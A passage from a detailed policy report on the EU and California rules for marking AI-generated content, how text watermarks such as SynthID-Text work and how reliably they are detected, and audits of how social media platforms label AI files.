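The European approach mainly increases the share of synthetic content that is marked and, if the marks are robust, the share of marks that survive. Recognising that content still depends on someone checking for the marks. Suppose providers mark 95% of synthetic content and 80% of the marks survive, but someone checks only 20% of the surviving ones. Only about 15% of synthetic content is then recognised. If 35% of all content is synthetic, removing the recognised items leaves a pool that is still 31% synthetic. A dataset builder who ran every provider's detector could recognise much more synthetic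 content with the same marks.

### Feasibility, deadlines and fines

Article 50(2) requires providers' marking methods to be reliable, robust, effective and interoperable only "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

The European Commission interprets these qualifiers fairly strictly. A method is technically feasible if a provider could implement it with technology available now, and a small company cannot call a method infeasible just because it lacks staff. The state of the art means accepted good practice, so providers do not have to adopt experimental research, but they must update their methods as practice improves. Cost can justify a weaker mark in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the car.

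The dates depend on the duty and on the age of the system:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain texts; providers must mark the output of newly launched systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers must also mark the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the Code of Practice must make their watermark detectors interoperable |

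An amendment to the Act adopted in July 2026 introduced the four-month grace period. Nobody has to go back and mark what AI systems produced before 2 August, so synthetic content already online by then can remain unmarked.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million can therefore be fined at most €300,000, and a company with a turnover of €100 billion at most €3 billion.

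National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, so it is the main supervisor for many of the largest providers. Anyone can file a complaint. Enforcement powers began on 2 August, according to a press release from the European Commission (2026), but the marking duty did not apply to existing systems until 2 December, so there is little record of enforcement yet.

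### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 does not specify which mark to use. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) translates the law into specific measures that companies can choose to adopt. The Code appeared on 10 June 2026, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate.

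Companies that sign the provider section of the European Code must generally add an imperceptible watermark to images, audio, video and formatted documents, and record in digitally signed metadata that AI generated or altered them. The Code is stricter on this point than China's rules, which require metadata but only encourage watermarks.

The Code names no product, but only C2PA meets its requirements for signed metadata, according to IPTC (2026), the press body that maintains the older unsigned metadata fields. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough for passages longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Claude's text watermark is one example.

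Signatories must also forbid users from removing the metadata, and they may not offer or promote tools for removing marks. When a user uploads a marked file for editing, they must try to preserve its existing metadata. If they release a system under an open-source licence, they need only tell users in the documentation that removing marks is bad practice.

Signatories must provide a way to detect every kind of mark. This can be a public specification, a program or an online service, and access is normally free. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very heavy use of a costly detector, but never journalists, researchers, regulators or civil society groups. The detector must report whether it found metadata, a watermark or something else. Providers may restrict text-watermark detectors to verified experts, because the results are less reliable and could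 mislead the public.

The robustness tests must cover compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, paraphrasing, and printing and rescanning, as well as deliberate attempts to remove or copy a mark. Classifiers are optional, because Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider them mature enough to meet the law's requirements. The European system is therefore weakest at identifying output from a generator that adds no marks.

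Someone with a suspicious picture currently has to try each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must reduce that burden. They can adopt a standard way to send queries to the right detector, add a publicly readable marker that shows which detector to use, build a shared detector, or use another method that works comparably well. For anyone who wants to sort billions of files, this requirement may be the most valuable part of the Code.

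The section for deployers deals with visible labels. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three free EU icons. Two show whether AI made the whole item or only changed it, and the third is a plain symbol that links to more information. In user tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the icons much better when the icons included a word such as "modified". Deployers may use their own label instead, but it must be recognisable at once without a click, and it must normally be embedded in the content.

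### Two counts of signatories

The European Commission (2026) says that about 190 organisations had signed one or both sections of the Code by the end of July. News reports give both this figure and 82, an August count that covers only the section for providers. The other organisations have promised to label what they publish but have not committed to marking the output of a generator.

The Commission updates its list as more organisations sign. A later version has 95 signatories for the section on providers and 192 for the section on deployers. About half of the provider signatories also signed the deployer section, so the total is roughly 235 organisations.

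The number of signatories is a poor measure of the share of AI content that carries a mark. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the provider section, and one of them may produce more images in a day than many of the smaller signatories do in a year. That version of the provider list did not include Adobe, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok or the company behind Grok.

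These companies still have to obey Article 50, but they must show in their own way that their methods are adequate. The European Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps, and warns that regulators may ask them for more information. The Commission also notes on its page about the Code that their cases may go to different national authorities, each of which makes its own assessment.

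Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) point out in *Watermarking* that signing the Code creates no legal presumption that a provider has met the Act's requirements. Signing mostly changes what regulators look at first, which is whether the provider has done what the Code says.

### California's version

California's AI Transparency Act applies only to generative AI providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users and are accessible in the state. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, audio and video their systems create, and must let users add a visible one. They must also provide a free public detection tool. The act doesn't require marks in text.

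A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed these duties from January to August 2026 and added others for platforms and device makers. The table compares the two laws.

| | EU, Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Any size | More than 1 million monthly users |
| Content to be marked | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Visible label | Deployers must label deepfakes and some texts | Providers must offer users the option |
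| Large platforms | Encouraged to preserve and show marks | From 1 January 2027, must check for standard provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it |
| Makers of cameras and phones | No duty | From 1 January 2028, must let users record provenance data in new devices' photos and recordings |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, with a lower cap for small firms | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

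The threshold leaves out many small generators, and someone looking for unmarked output could easily switch to one. Yet California also imposes a platform duty and a device duty, which Article 50 does not. The platform duty should increase recognition of AI output, at least for files that still have readable metadata when uploaded. The device duty could make signed photographs, which some cameras and phones already produce, much more common.

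The penalties also differ greatly. A provider that had no detector from 2 August to 2 December would owe about $610,000 if a court treated the absence as one continuing violation. That could hurt a small company, but it is probably less than a large one would spend to build and run a good detector.

### What testers found in August

The human rights group WITNESS and Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for the detectors soon after the two laws took effect. They chose 13 companies that appeared to exceed California's threshold, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Midjourney and the voice generator ElevenLabs. They left out Anthropic because its models don't generate photorealistic images or videos.

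Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. The testers ran 243 tests on the tools they had found. Only one company's detector identified all the images made with that company's own AI tool.

Indicator refers to both Californian and European law, but the missing detectors look more like violations of Californian law, because California's duty applied at once while the EU gave existing systems until December. The Code also lets a provider meet part of the detection duty with a public specification, so a company that uses C2PA metadata could point to checking tools that others have built, although those tools would not help anyone find the company's watermark.

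The test results are harder to excuse because checking a company's own images for its own mark is about the easiest detection task in this field. The company's detector doesn't have to recognise another company's output or guess from the pixels alone. If most detectors still miss some images, they probably miss a larger share of files that have passed through several apps.

The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, found that Google's detector missed a Google AI image when someone had photographed it on a screen. It also cites a Reuters test from July in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. The Code lists both cropping and photographing a screen among the ordinary changes that a mark should withstand, as far as technically feasible.

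An earlier survey, conducted in 2025 by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, gives a rough baseline for marking. It found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of 50 widely used AI image generators and adequate visible labelling of deepfakes in 18%. The August census does not show how much this has changed, because it covered fewer and larger companies and tested detectors rather than marks. Neither study measures the share of content that is marked, which depends heavily on what the most popular generators do. Repeating both studies now that the European grace period is over would be a good first test of the law.

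### No pass mark and no outside audit

Neither Article 50 nor the Code specifies how often a detector may fail before its provider breaks the law. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates", but the Code does not define "low". Bontcheva and colleagues state that there is no quantitative metric for effectiveness and ask for an assessment of whether people can use and understand the results.

Signatories to the Code test their own marks, using internal benchmarks and industry practice until recognised benchmarks exist. They may invite independent experts but don't have to. If regulators make a reasoned request, signatories must give them compliance documents and access to their marking and detection tools, but the Code does not require them to publish the test results. WITNESS (2026) had objected to an earlier draft partly because it wanted stronger requirements for public reporting.

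The choice of benchmark can decide which company's detector looks better. For example, one company's detector might recognise 99% of untouched images but only 40% of altered ones, while a competitor's recognises 90% and 85%. If 5% of the test images are altered, the first detector scores 96% and the second 90%. If 70% are altered, which may be closer to what circulates on social media, they score 58% and 87%. Each company could honestly report a good result from a test set that suited it.

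Defenders of the current approach can reply that it is too early to set a fixed numerical threshold. IPTC says that no existing technique is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable all at once. A threshold that is easy to meet for video might be impossible for a short paragraph of text, and one chosen in 2026 could soon be too lenient. Under the Code, the AI Office is expected to endorse common benchmarks later, and the Commission planned to set up two task forces of signatories in September 2026 to share practices and help improve the methods. In the meantime, regulators can demand access to the marking and detection tools and test them.

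This is a reasonable argument against a single permanent threshold, but a much weaker one for keeping error rates private. Delbianco and colleagues describe a more open system for text, in which a provider would issue a certificate stating which lengths, languages and edits it had tested. The certificate would set separate limits on how often the detector wrongly attributes a text to the provider's model and how often it wrongly rules that model out. The detector could also return "inconclusive". In their simulation, edited passages of around 200 tokens, the length at which the Code starts to require a watermark, could still be too short for a definite result.

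With similar figures for images, audio and video, outsiders could estimate how often marks survive and compare providers, even before anyone agreed on a passing threshold. Providers that follow the Code already have to measure error rates before they launch a system and regularly afterwards, so publishing those rates would take little extra work.

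## Watermarks in text from Gemini and Claude

Most of the image detectors that Indicator tested in August missed some of their own company's AI-generated images. Text is harder to mark than images because copied text carries no metadata, so a hidden mark can only be in the choice of words. A short paragraph has few word choices that can carry the mark.

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) of Google DeepMind described the best-documented method, SynthID-Text, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Google uses it in its chatbot Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude.

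### How SynthID-Text picks a word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text keeps those probabilities but changes how the model draws the token.

Suppose a model has written "The hikers were cold and", that each word is one token, and that only three words could come next. The software combines a secret key with the last four words and computes several scores for each candidate, each either 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key. With three scores per word, the result might be:

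| Candidate | Probability | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tired | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wet | 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| hungry | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The software now draws eight candidates using the model's own probabilities, so likely words come up several times. Suppose it draws tired, wet, tired, tired, hungry, tired, wet and hungry. It pairs them off in a knockout tournament and settles ties at random:

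1. The first score decides the first round. "Wet" beats "tired", "tired" meets itself, "hungry" beats "tired", and "wet" ties with "hungry" but happens to go through.
2. The second score decides the next round. "Tired" beats "wet", and the other "wet" ties with "hungry" and again goes through.
3. The third score decides the final, in which "wet" beats "tired".

The model writes "wet", whose three scores average 0.67. A detector with the key can later recompute the scores for every word in the text, without running the model, and average them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, because a writer who doesn't know the key picks high-scoring and low-scoring words equally often. Marked text should average slightly more.

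The scores change when the preceding four words are different, and "tired" may then benefit. Dathathri and colleagues prove that when each match has exactly two competitors, every word still appears as often as the model's probabilities dictate, averaged over the random scores. Gemini uses this setting, which they call non-distortionary. More competitors per match would make the watermark stronger but the text worse. Even in the non-distortionary setting, a model's answers to the same question become more alike.

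### Length and freedom of choice

How much a word adds to the signal depends on how much choice the model had. Take a tournament with a single round, and let C be the probability that both draws produce the same word, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. If the words are the same, the winner's score is 1 half the time. If they differ, it is 1 unless both words have a 0, so it is 1 three quarters of the time. Delbianco and colleagues give the combined result:

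probability that the winner scores 1 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

For the hikers, C is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and in 65.5% of cases the winner scores 1. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's most famous work, whose title begins with "Principia" and can only continue with "Mathematica". If the model gives that word a probability of 99%, then in 50.5% of cases the winner scores 1, almost the same as in unmarked text.

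Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because random variation averages out. The average score of an unmarked text typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.07 over 50 words, but by less than 0.02 over 800. The next table shows roughly how often a one-round detector would recognise marked text if it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked text. "Open" words offer as much choice as the word in the hikers example, and all other words offer as little as "Mathematica".

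| Length in words | Every word open | Half of the words open | One word in ten open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 11% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 47% | 4% |
| 400 | over 99% | 81% | 6% |
| 800 | over 99% | 99% | 11% |

More rounds would raise these rates, because each word would then carry more scores. Later rounds add less, though, because each round leaves less choice for the next. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

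Progress in AI may also make text harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can further narrow the choice of words.

### Who marks text now

Before adopting the watermark for Gemini in 2024, Google sent a random share of real queries to a marked model and the same number to an unmarked one. Across nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate test with a smaller model, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference.

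Anthropic followed Google in watermarking text when the European marking duty began. Every Claude model released after 2 August 2026 marks its text, and users cannot switch this off. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* that the mark applies worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it to one region.

Anthropic has since extended the mark to older models, some as old as Claude Opus 3, according to its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the default settings for how the model picks words. Claude's output also carries the mark when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

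Anthropic says on its support page that a passage may have no detectable mark if it is very short, or if someone has heavily edited, paraphrased or translated it or mixed it into other writing. It also says that factual passages and code generally contain less of the watermark, because they leave less choice in what to write.

In August Anthropic promised a detection service "soon", but by early December it was still in private preview. Anthropic offers access to eligible organisations such as regulators, the media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some companies that need to check their own Claude output. The public can check files for Claude's Content Credentials but cannot check text for Claude's watermark. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) describes this gap.

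OpenAI has been more cautious. It built a text watermark years ago but said in 2024 that it had not released it because of false positives, among other concerns. In October 2026 it announced a watermark called textGrain for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU. Developers elsewhere can switch it on for some models, but text that ChatGPT writes for a user in Brazil has no mark by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations".

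### An independent test of the public method

Outsiders cannot compare marked and unmarked text from the same deployed model because no company has released matching samples. In *Watermarks Without Verification* (September 2026), Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday instead tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two fairly small models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

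For each of 500 open-ended prompts, each model wrote a watermarked and an unmarked answer from the same random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. It also wrote a second unmarked answer from a different seed, so the researchers could tell the watermark's effect from the normal variation between answers. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten samples per problem. They set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked text.

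| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Separation score for prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Separation score for code | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Marked code that passed its tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked code that passed its tests | 61.4% | 63.8% |

The separation score is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

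The detector missed 61% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens, the length above which the European Code of Practice requires a watermark. The passages were unedited, and the detector had the right key. If the deployed systems performed like this, most short AI-generated texts would go unrecognised even if a law got all of them watermarked.

Detecting the watermark in code was close to chance, partly because programs leave little freedom in the choice of tokens and partly because the samples were short. Fewer than 1% of Gemma samples reached 200 tokens. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart.

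The watermark had no measurable effect on prose quality beyond that of changing the random seed. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, changed by 0.3% on average. An AI judge rated most pairs of marked and unmarked answers as ties, and the marked answers had overall win rates of 50.1% and 51.5%. Gemma's code was about as good with the watermark as without it, but the share of Llama's programs that passed their tests fell by 3.1 percentage points. This loss was small, but its uncertainty range extended slightly beyond the five-point limit set in advance.

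These figures are for the public method, so detection rates for Gemini and Claude could be higher or lower. The test used English prompts and a detector that averages the scores, while Google's public software also includes a trained detector that may do better. But the deployed models are more advanced and may leave less choice between words, which would make detection harder. Outsiders don't know how strong Claude's watermark is or whether Anthropic turns it off when there is too little choice between words.

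OpenAI's own results look better. According to Rijo, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, also with a target of 1% false positives. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. The two tests used different models, texts and watermarks, so they do not show which watermark is better. In both, detection improved with length and was much worse on material that leaves little choice of words.

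### Editing and the impossibility result

The watermark usually remains after light edits, but a complete rewrite removes it. In the version of SynthID-Text that Dathathri and colleagues tested, a word's scores depend on that word and the four before it, so changing one word can change the scores of five. By a formula from Delbianco and colleagues, changing a tenth of the words at random leaves about 59% (0.9 to the fifth power) of the words with their original scores. After that, the signal might still be clear in a long text but not in a short one.

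Anthropic's assurance that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely" is therefore hard to assess without knowing the length of the text and the detector's threshold. According to the headline of Rijo's report on OpenAI's tests, detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed, which suggests that a watermark can become hard to detect after fairly little editing. Translation reduces detection further, to near chance.

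Better engineering might improve these numbers, but there is a theoretical limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase without significantly reducing the quality of the output. It proves that no such watermark can exist if the attacker can judge whether an output is still good and produce altered versions of it. The paper also reports removing the marks of every scheme tested, with only minor loss of quality.

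The proof applies only to someone who has both abilities. Some deployed watermarks may still be useful, because most people who paste a chatbot's answer into a document aren't trying to hide anything, and their text may keep its mark. But Zhang and colleagues expect the two assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because a good model can both judge and rewrite text.

### Human writing with a machine's mark

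A text watermark shows that a model chose some of the words, but not who had the ideas or wrote the first draft. If Claude only corrects the punctuation in a person's essay, nearly all the words are still the person's and the mark will probably be too weak to detect. If Claude rewrites the essay thoroughly, the detector can't distinguish the result from an essay Claude wrote itself.

Translations are an extreme case because Claude chooses every word. If a Portuguese novelist uses Claude to translate her own book into English, the translation will carry a full watermark, even though European law does not require one. The mark may help a developer who wants to find machine-translated text, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that a machine invented the story.

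Watermarks may also disadvantage non-native speakers of English. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes research on essays whose writers had used AI only for permitted help. Essays by non-native speakers carried a stronger watermark than those by native speakers because the AI had changed more of their words, so detectors flagged them more often. A teacher who treated the watermark as proof of cheating would penalise some students for needing more corrections, even if they had followed the rules.

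Dathathri and colleagues describe a detector that can give no answer when the evidence is weak, and Google's released version can return "uncertain". This option reduces errors on borderline texts, but it doesn't help with a human essay heavily edited by AI, which may have a clear watermark.

### What users objected to

Anthropic's announcement caused a much larger public reaction than Google's had two years earlier. Nemecek and colleagues report that thousands of people joined the online discussion within days and that some cancelled their subscriptions. A tool that supposedly removed the watermark collected more than ten thousand endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

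Many users expected the watermark to damage Claude's answers, especially code. Anthropic replied that its internal tests had found no effect on content, creativity or readability, and that it does not apply the watermark where code must be exact. The September test broadly supports Anthropic's claims for prose but leaves some doubt about code. To settle the question for Claude itself, researchers would need to compare matched samples with and without the watermark, which Anthropic could easily produce.

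Others feared that the mark secretly identifies the user. Anthropic says the mark contains no information about any person, organisation or conversation, and the published version of SynthID-Text carries no message. But a company could give every customer a different key and identify the source of a text by checking which key matched. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside experiment could reveal this, so only an independent audit of the keys could confirm Anthropic's denial.

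Anthropic says it inserts no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens. This claim is easier to check, because anyone can inspect the text and the bill, and the results so far are consistent with it.

The watermark tends to survive light edits but not a full rewrite. Some users called it useless because it was easy to remove, and others called it inescapable, but both claims are too strong.

### A separate detector for every company

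As with pictures, someone checking an anonymous article has to try each company's detector in turn. Text that has passed through two models is even harder to check. If ChatGPT drafts an article and Claude rewrites it, Claude's watermark may replace much of ChatGPT's. Nemecek and colleagues consider it an open question how to check such text.

Using many detectors also produces more false alarms. If ten independent detectors each flag 1% of unmarked text, together they will flag 9.6% of it. To bring the combined rate back to about 1%, each detector would have to flag only 0.1%, so it would miss more marked text. In the one-round example above, the detector would catch about 54% of 400-word passages in which half of the words are open, down from 81%.

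The Code of Practice requires interoperability from February 2027, which could spare users from making separate queries, but companies can still restrict who can send queries. Anthropic's list of eligible organisations does not mention AI developers who want to filter other people's text out of their training data, and it excludes most ordinary readers. Nemecek and colleagues propose a common interface that returns a score with stated error rates. They also propose independent audits and a way to dispute a result without relying on the company that produced it.

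## What social media platforms do with labelled files

Hidden marks in images and videos are of little use on social media unless platforms read them and leave them in the file. The AI Act encourages platforms to do this but doesn't require it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) goes somewhat further for the largest platforms.

### Article 35 of the Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. These platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, such as risks to elections or public security, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. One possible measure, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to make deepfakes "distinguishable through prominent markings" and give users an easy way to mark such content themselves.

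The law does not oblige platforms to mark deepfakes. *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes*, a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that a platform's response "may include" such markings. One unlabelled deepfake therefore doesn't put a platform in breach. A regulator would probably have to show that the platform's efforts as a whole were inadequate for the risk, which is much harder.

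The European Commission's (2024) election guidelines recommend that the largest platforms clearly label deepfakes and keep the labels when people reshare them. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have also signed a code of conduct on disinformation that commits them to detecting manipulative AI content and warning users about it. But no guidance specifies what share of deepfakes a platform must find, what the label should look like or how to deal with false labels.

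Article 35(1)(k) is broader than the AI Act. It covers realistic fakes made with any technique, including ordinary computer graphics, and it applies regardless of who posted them. It therefore covers the fake flood picture, which a private person may post without a label under the AI Act. Instagram requires creators to declare realistic video and audio but not still images, so viewers there will see a label on the picture only if Instagram adds one.

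### An upload test with ten generators

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), from the universities of Maastricht and St. Gallen, reports the most thorough test of what platforms do with labelled files. On 21 September 2026, the researchers asked ten widely used AI tools for a highly realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. Three tools provided only one of the two, which left 17 files.

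The researchers checked the 17 files with four free tools and found machine-readable marks in 15 of them. The other two, both from the company Luma, had only a visible logo. The researchers posted all 17 files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and also posted the eight videos among them on YouTube, for 59 uploads in total. After 24 hours, they recorded which posts had received an automatic AI label.

The table shows the overall results and those for three companies whose files all contained valid Content Credentials.

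| Platform | All uploads labelled | Google's files | OpenAI's files | Adobe's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Leaving out Luma's unmarked files raises the rate only to 65%. These were easy cases, because nobody had edited the files or tried to hide their origin. TikTok and YouTube both say they read Content Credentials, yet both failed to label OpenAI's files. Results for Chinese generators also varied widely.

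Instagram and YouTube each labelled one of Luma's files, although the researchers had found no machine-readable mark in it. Either these platforms can recognise some AI content without a mark, or the files contained a mark that none of the four checking tools could read.

The test used only one prompt, one day and one account, with at most two files from each generator, so the difference between TikTok and YouTube could easily be due to chance. The overall finding is less likely to be due to chance, since every platform missed at least two files and three of the four platforms missed files with valid credentials.

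### What remains after a download

Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded what they could before deleting their posts. Instagram allowed downloads only of videos and X only of images, while TikTok allowed downloads of everything. On YouTube, they used the creator's own account to download.

Most of the original marks were gone. The main exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find, which fits the expectation that watermarks survive processing better than metadata. But only four of the 17 files originally had a SynthID watermark. Someone who downloads one of the other 13 from a social network and posts it elsewhere may therefore unintentionally give the next platform a file with no readable marks.

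TikTok did better than the others. When it had labelled a file as AI-generated, it consistently wrote that label into the downloaded copy, both in ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials, much as China's rules require platforms to do. YouTube added credentials to some files. So a large platform can pass on AI labels if it chooses to. But TikTok had failed to label seven of the 17 files, so it had no label of its own to pass on for those.

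### Deepfakes in circulation

Rijsbosch and colleagues collected public posts at the end of August 2026 to see how much of the deceptive content already in circulation has a label. They searched the four platforms for 15 words related to systemic risks, such as "war", "storm" and "migrants", and for five words about AI, such as "deepfake". They had 10,722 posts after removing duplicates and older posts.

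Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts by hand, 125 from each platform. They used the European Commission's July guidelines to decide which were deepfakes. They found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts from the risk searches, and 14 of these (33%) had an AI label on the platform.

With so few deepfakes in the sample, sampling error alone means the true labelling rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. Even at 48%, most deepfakes would be unlabelled. A user who ignored the labelled deepfakes in this sample would still see 29 others among 386 posts, or 7.5%, down from 11%.

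Across both kinds of search, the deepfakes with a public view count had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few must have had very large audiences. The researchers found fabricated war footage, many fake videos of politicians, and AI-generated segments hidden inside longer compilations. When they checked again two to four weeks later, only four of the 75 deepfakes in the sample had disappeared, and two of those had been labelled.

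Labels were much more common on posts from the AI searches. Someone who tags a video "madewithai" is not trying to fool anyone and is probably more willing to declare that it is AI-generated or leave its metadata intact. An average across all AI content therefore overstates how often the content most likely to mislead is labelled.

Creators' visible marks added little to platform labels and captions. Of 141 posts that the researchers identified as AI-generated or computer-rendered, 31 showed a logo or written notice in the picture. Fourteen of these had only Gemini's small symbol in a corner. Six of the 31 had neither a platform label nor a mention of AI in the caption.

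In the full collection, creators had added 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok. X and YouTube do not reveal who added a label. About 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which a viewer has to open, so they hardly count as "prominent markings".

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many marks survive. If creators also added 40% of the labels on the 14 deepfakes, the platforms recognised about 20% of the 43 deepfakes themselves. If platforms recognise 65% of files with intact marks, as in the upload test, then only about 30% of the deepfakes arrived with a readable mark. The others had lost their marks or never had one. The real figure could be quite different, because the two samples differ and at least one platform also labels files without marks.

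### What the annotators may have missed

Rijsbosch and colleagues counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably classified the best fakes as genuine. The 33% labelling rate could therefore be too high or too low. The true rate is lower if the best fakes come from skilled deceivers who strip the marks, and higher if many convincing fakes still have metadata that platforms can read but viewers can't see. Five posts that the annotators had judged genuine or unclear carried an AI label.

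Annotators also had difficulty deciding what counts as a deepfake, with pairs agreeing on 84% of posts before they discussed their differences. The risk searches found an average of only about 11 deepfakes per platform, too few to rank the platforms by how well they label them.

The sample does not represent everything on the four platforms. Different search words would have found different posts, and the recommendation systems influenced which ones appeared. The study makes no finding on whether any platform broke the law.

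### Comparison with earlier audits

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the research group AI Forensics of search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the top results on TikTok contained AI imagery. Of the AI posts the group found there on 16 June, 58% had no label or other disclosure. Ten days later the figure was 41%. On Instagram the group found only 13 AI posts, three of them labelled.

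Indicator twice tested whether Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube label AI-generated uploads. In the first test, published in October 2025, the platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools. The second test, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images.

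| Date | What the researchers examined | What counted as a label | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI posts in TikTok search results | TikTok's label, or the creator's own caption or hashtag | 42%, then 59% |
| June 2025 | AI posts in Instagram search results | Instagram's label | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| October 2025 | Test uploads to five platforms | The platform's label | 169 of 516 (33%) |
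| March 2026 | Test uploads to five platforms | The platform's label | 14% to 67%, depending on the platform |
| August 2026 | Deepfakes from risk searches on four platforms | The platform's label, whoever added it | 14 of 43 (33%) |
| September 2026 | Test uploads to four platforms | The platform's automatic label | 36 of 59 (61%) |

The studies' methods differ too much for the last column to show a trend. Test uploads show whether a platform recognises a new file, whereas posts already in circulation may have lost their marks long before. The two sets of test uploads also used different platforms and generators. Indicator included LinkedIn and Pinterest but not X, and its March test used tools from three companies rather than ten. AI Forensics counted a hashtag such as "#ai" as disclosure, while the 2026 study did not. The rise from 42% to 59% within ten days suggests that such figures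 can vary considerably even when the method stays the same.

Labelling has improved in some ways, though. In June 2025, creators had added all but one of the TikTok labels that Stanusch and colleagues found. By August 2026, TikTok itself was adding most of the labels. Instagram now shows AI labels on its website, which it did not do in 2025. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of the AI content in Indicator's second test than in its first.

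Instagram appears to have caught up since. In the September test, it labelled all five files that came from the three companies covered by Indicator's March test. If it still recognised only one file in seven, the chance of it labelling all five would be less than 1 in 10,000. Five files are too few to estimate how often Instagram labels such files now, but either its software or the marks in the files have almost certainly changed.

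Platforms may not improve steadily at labelling. In March YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video in the test. The miss could be a one-off failure or the result of a difference between two of OpenAI's tools. An update could also have broken labelling that used to work, which a platform might not notice without regular tests.

### Why platforms miss marked files

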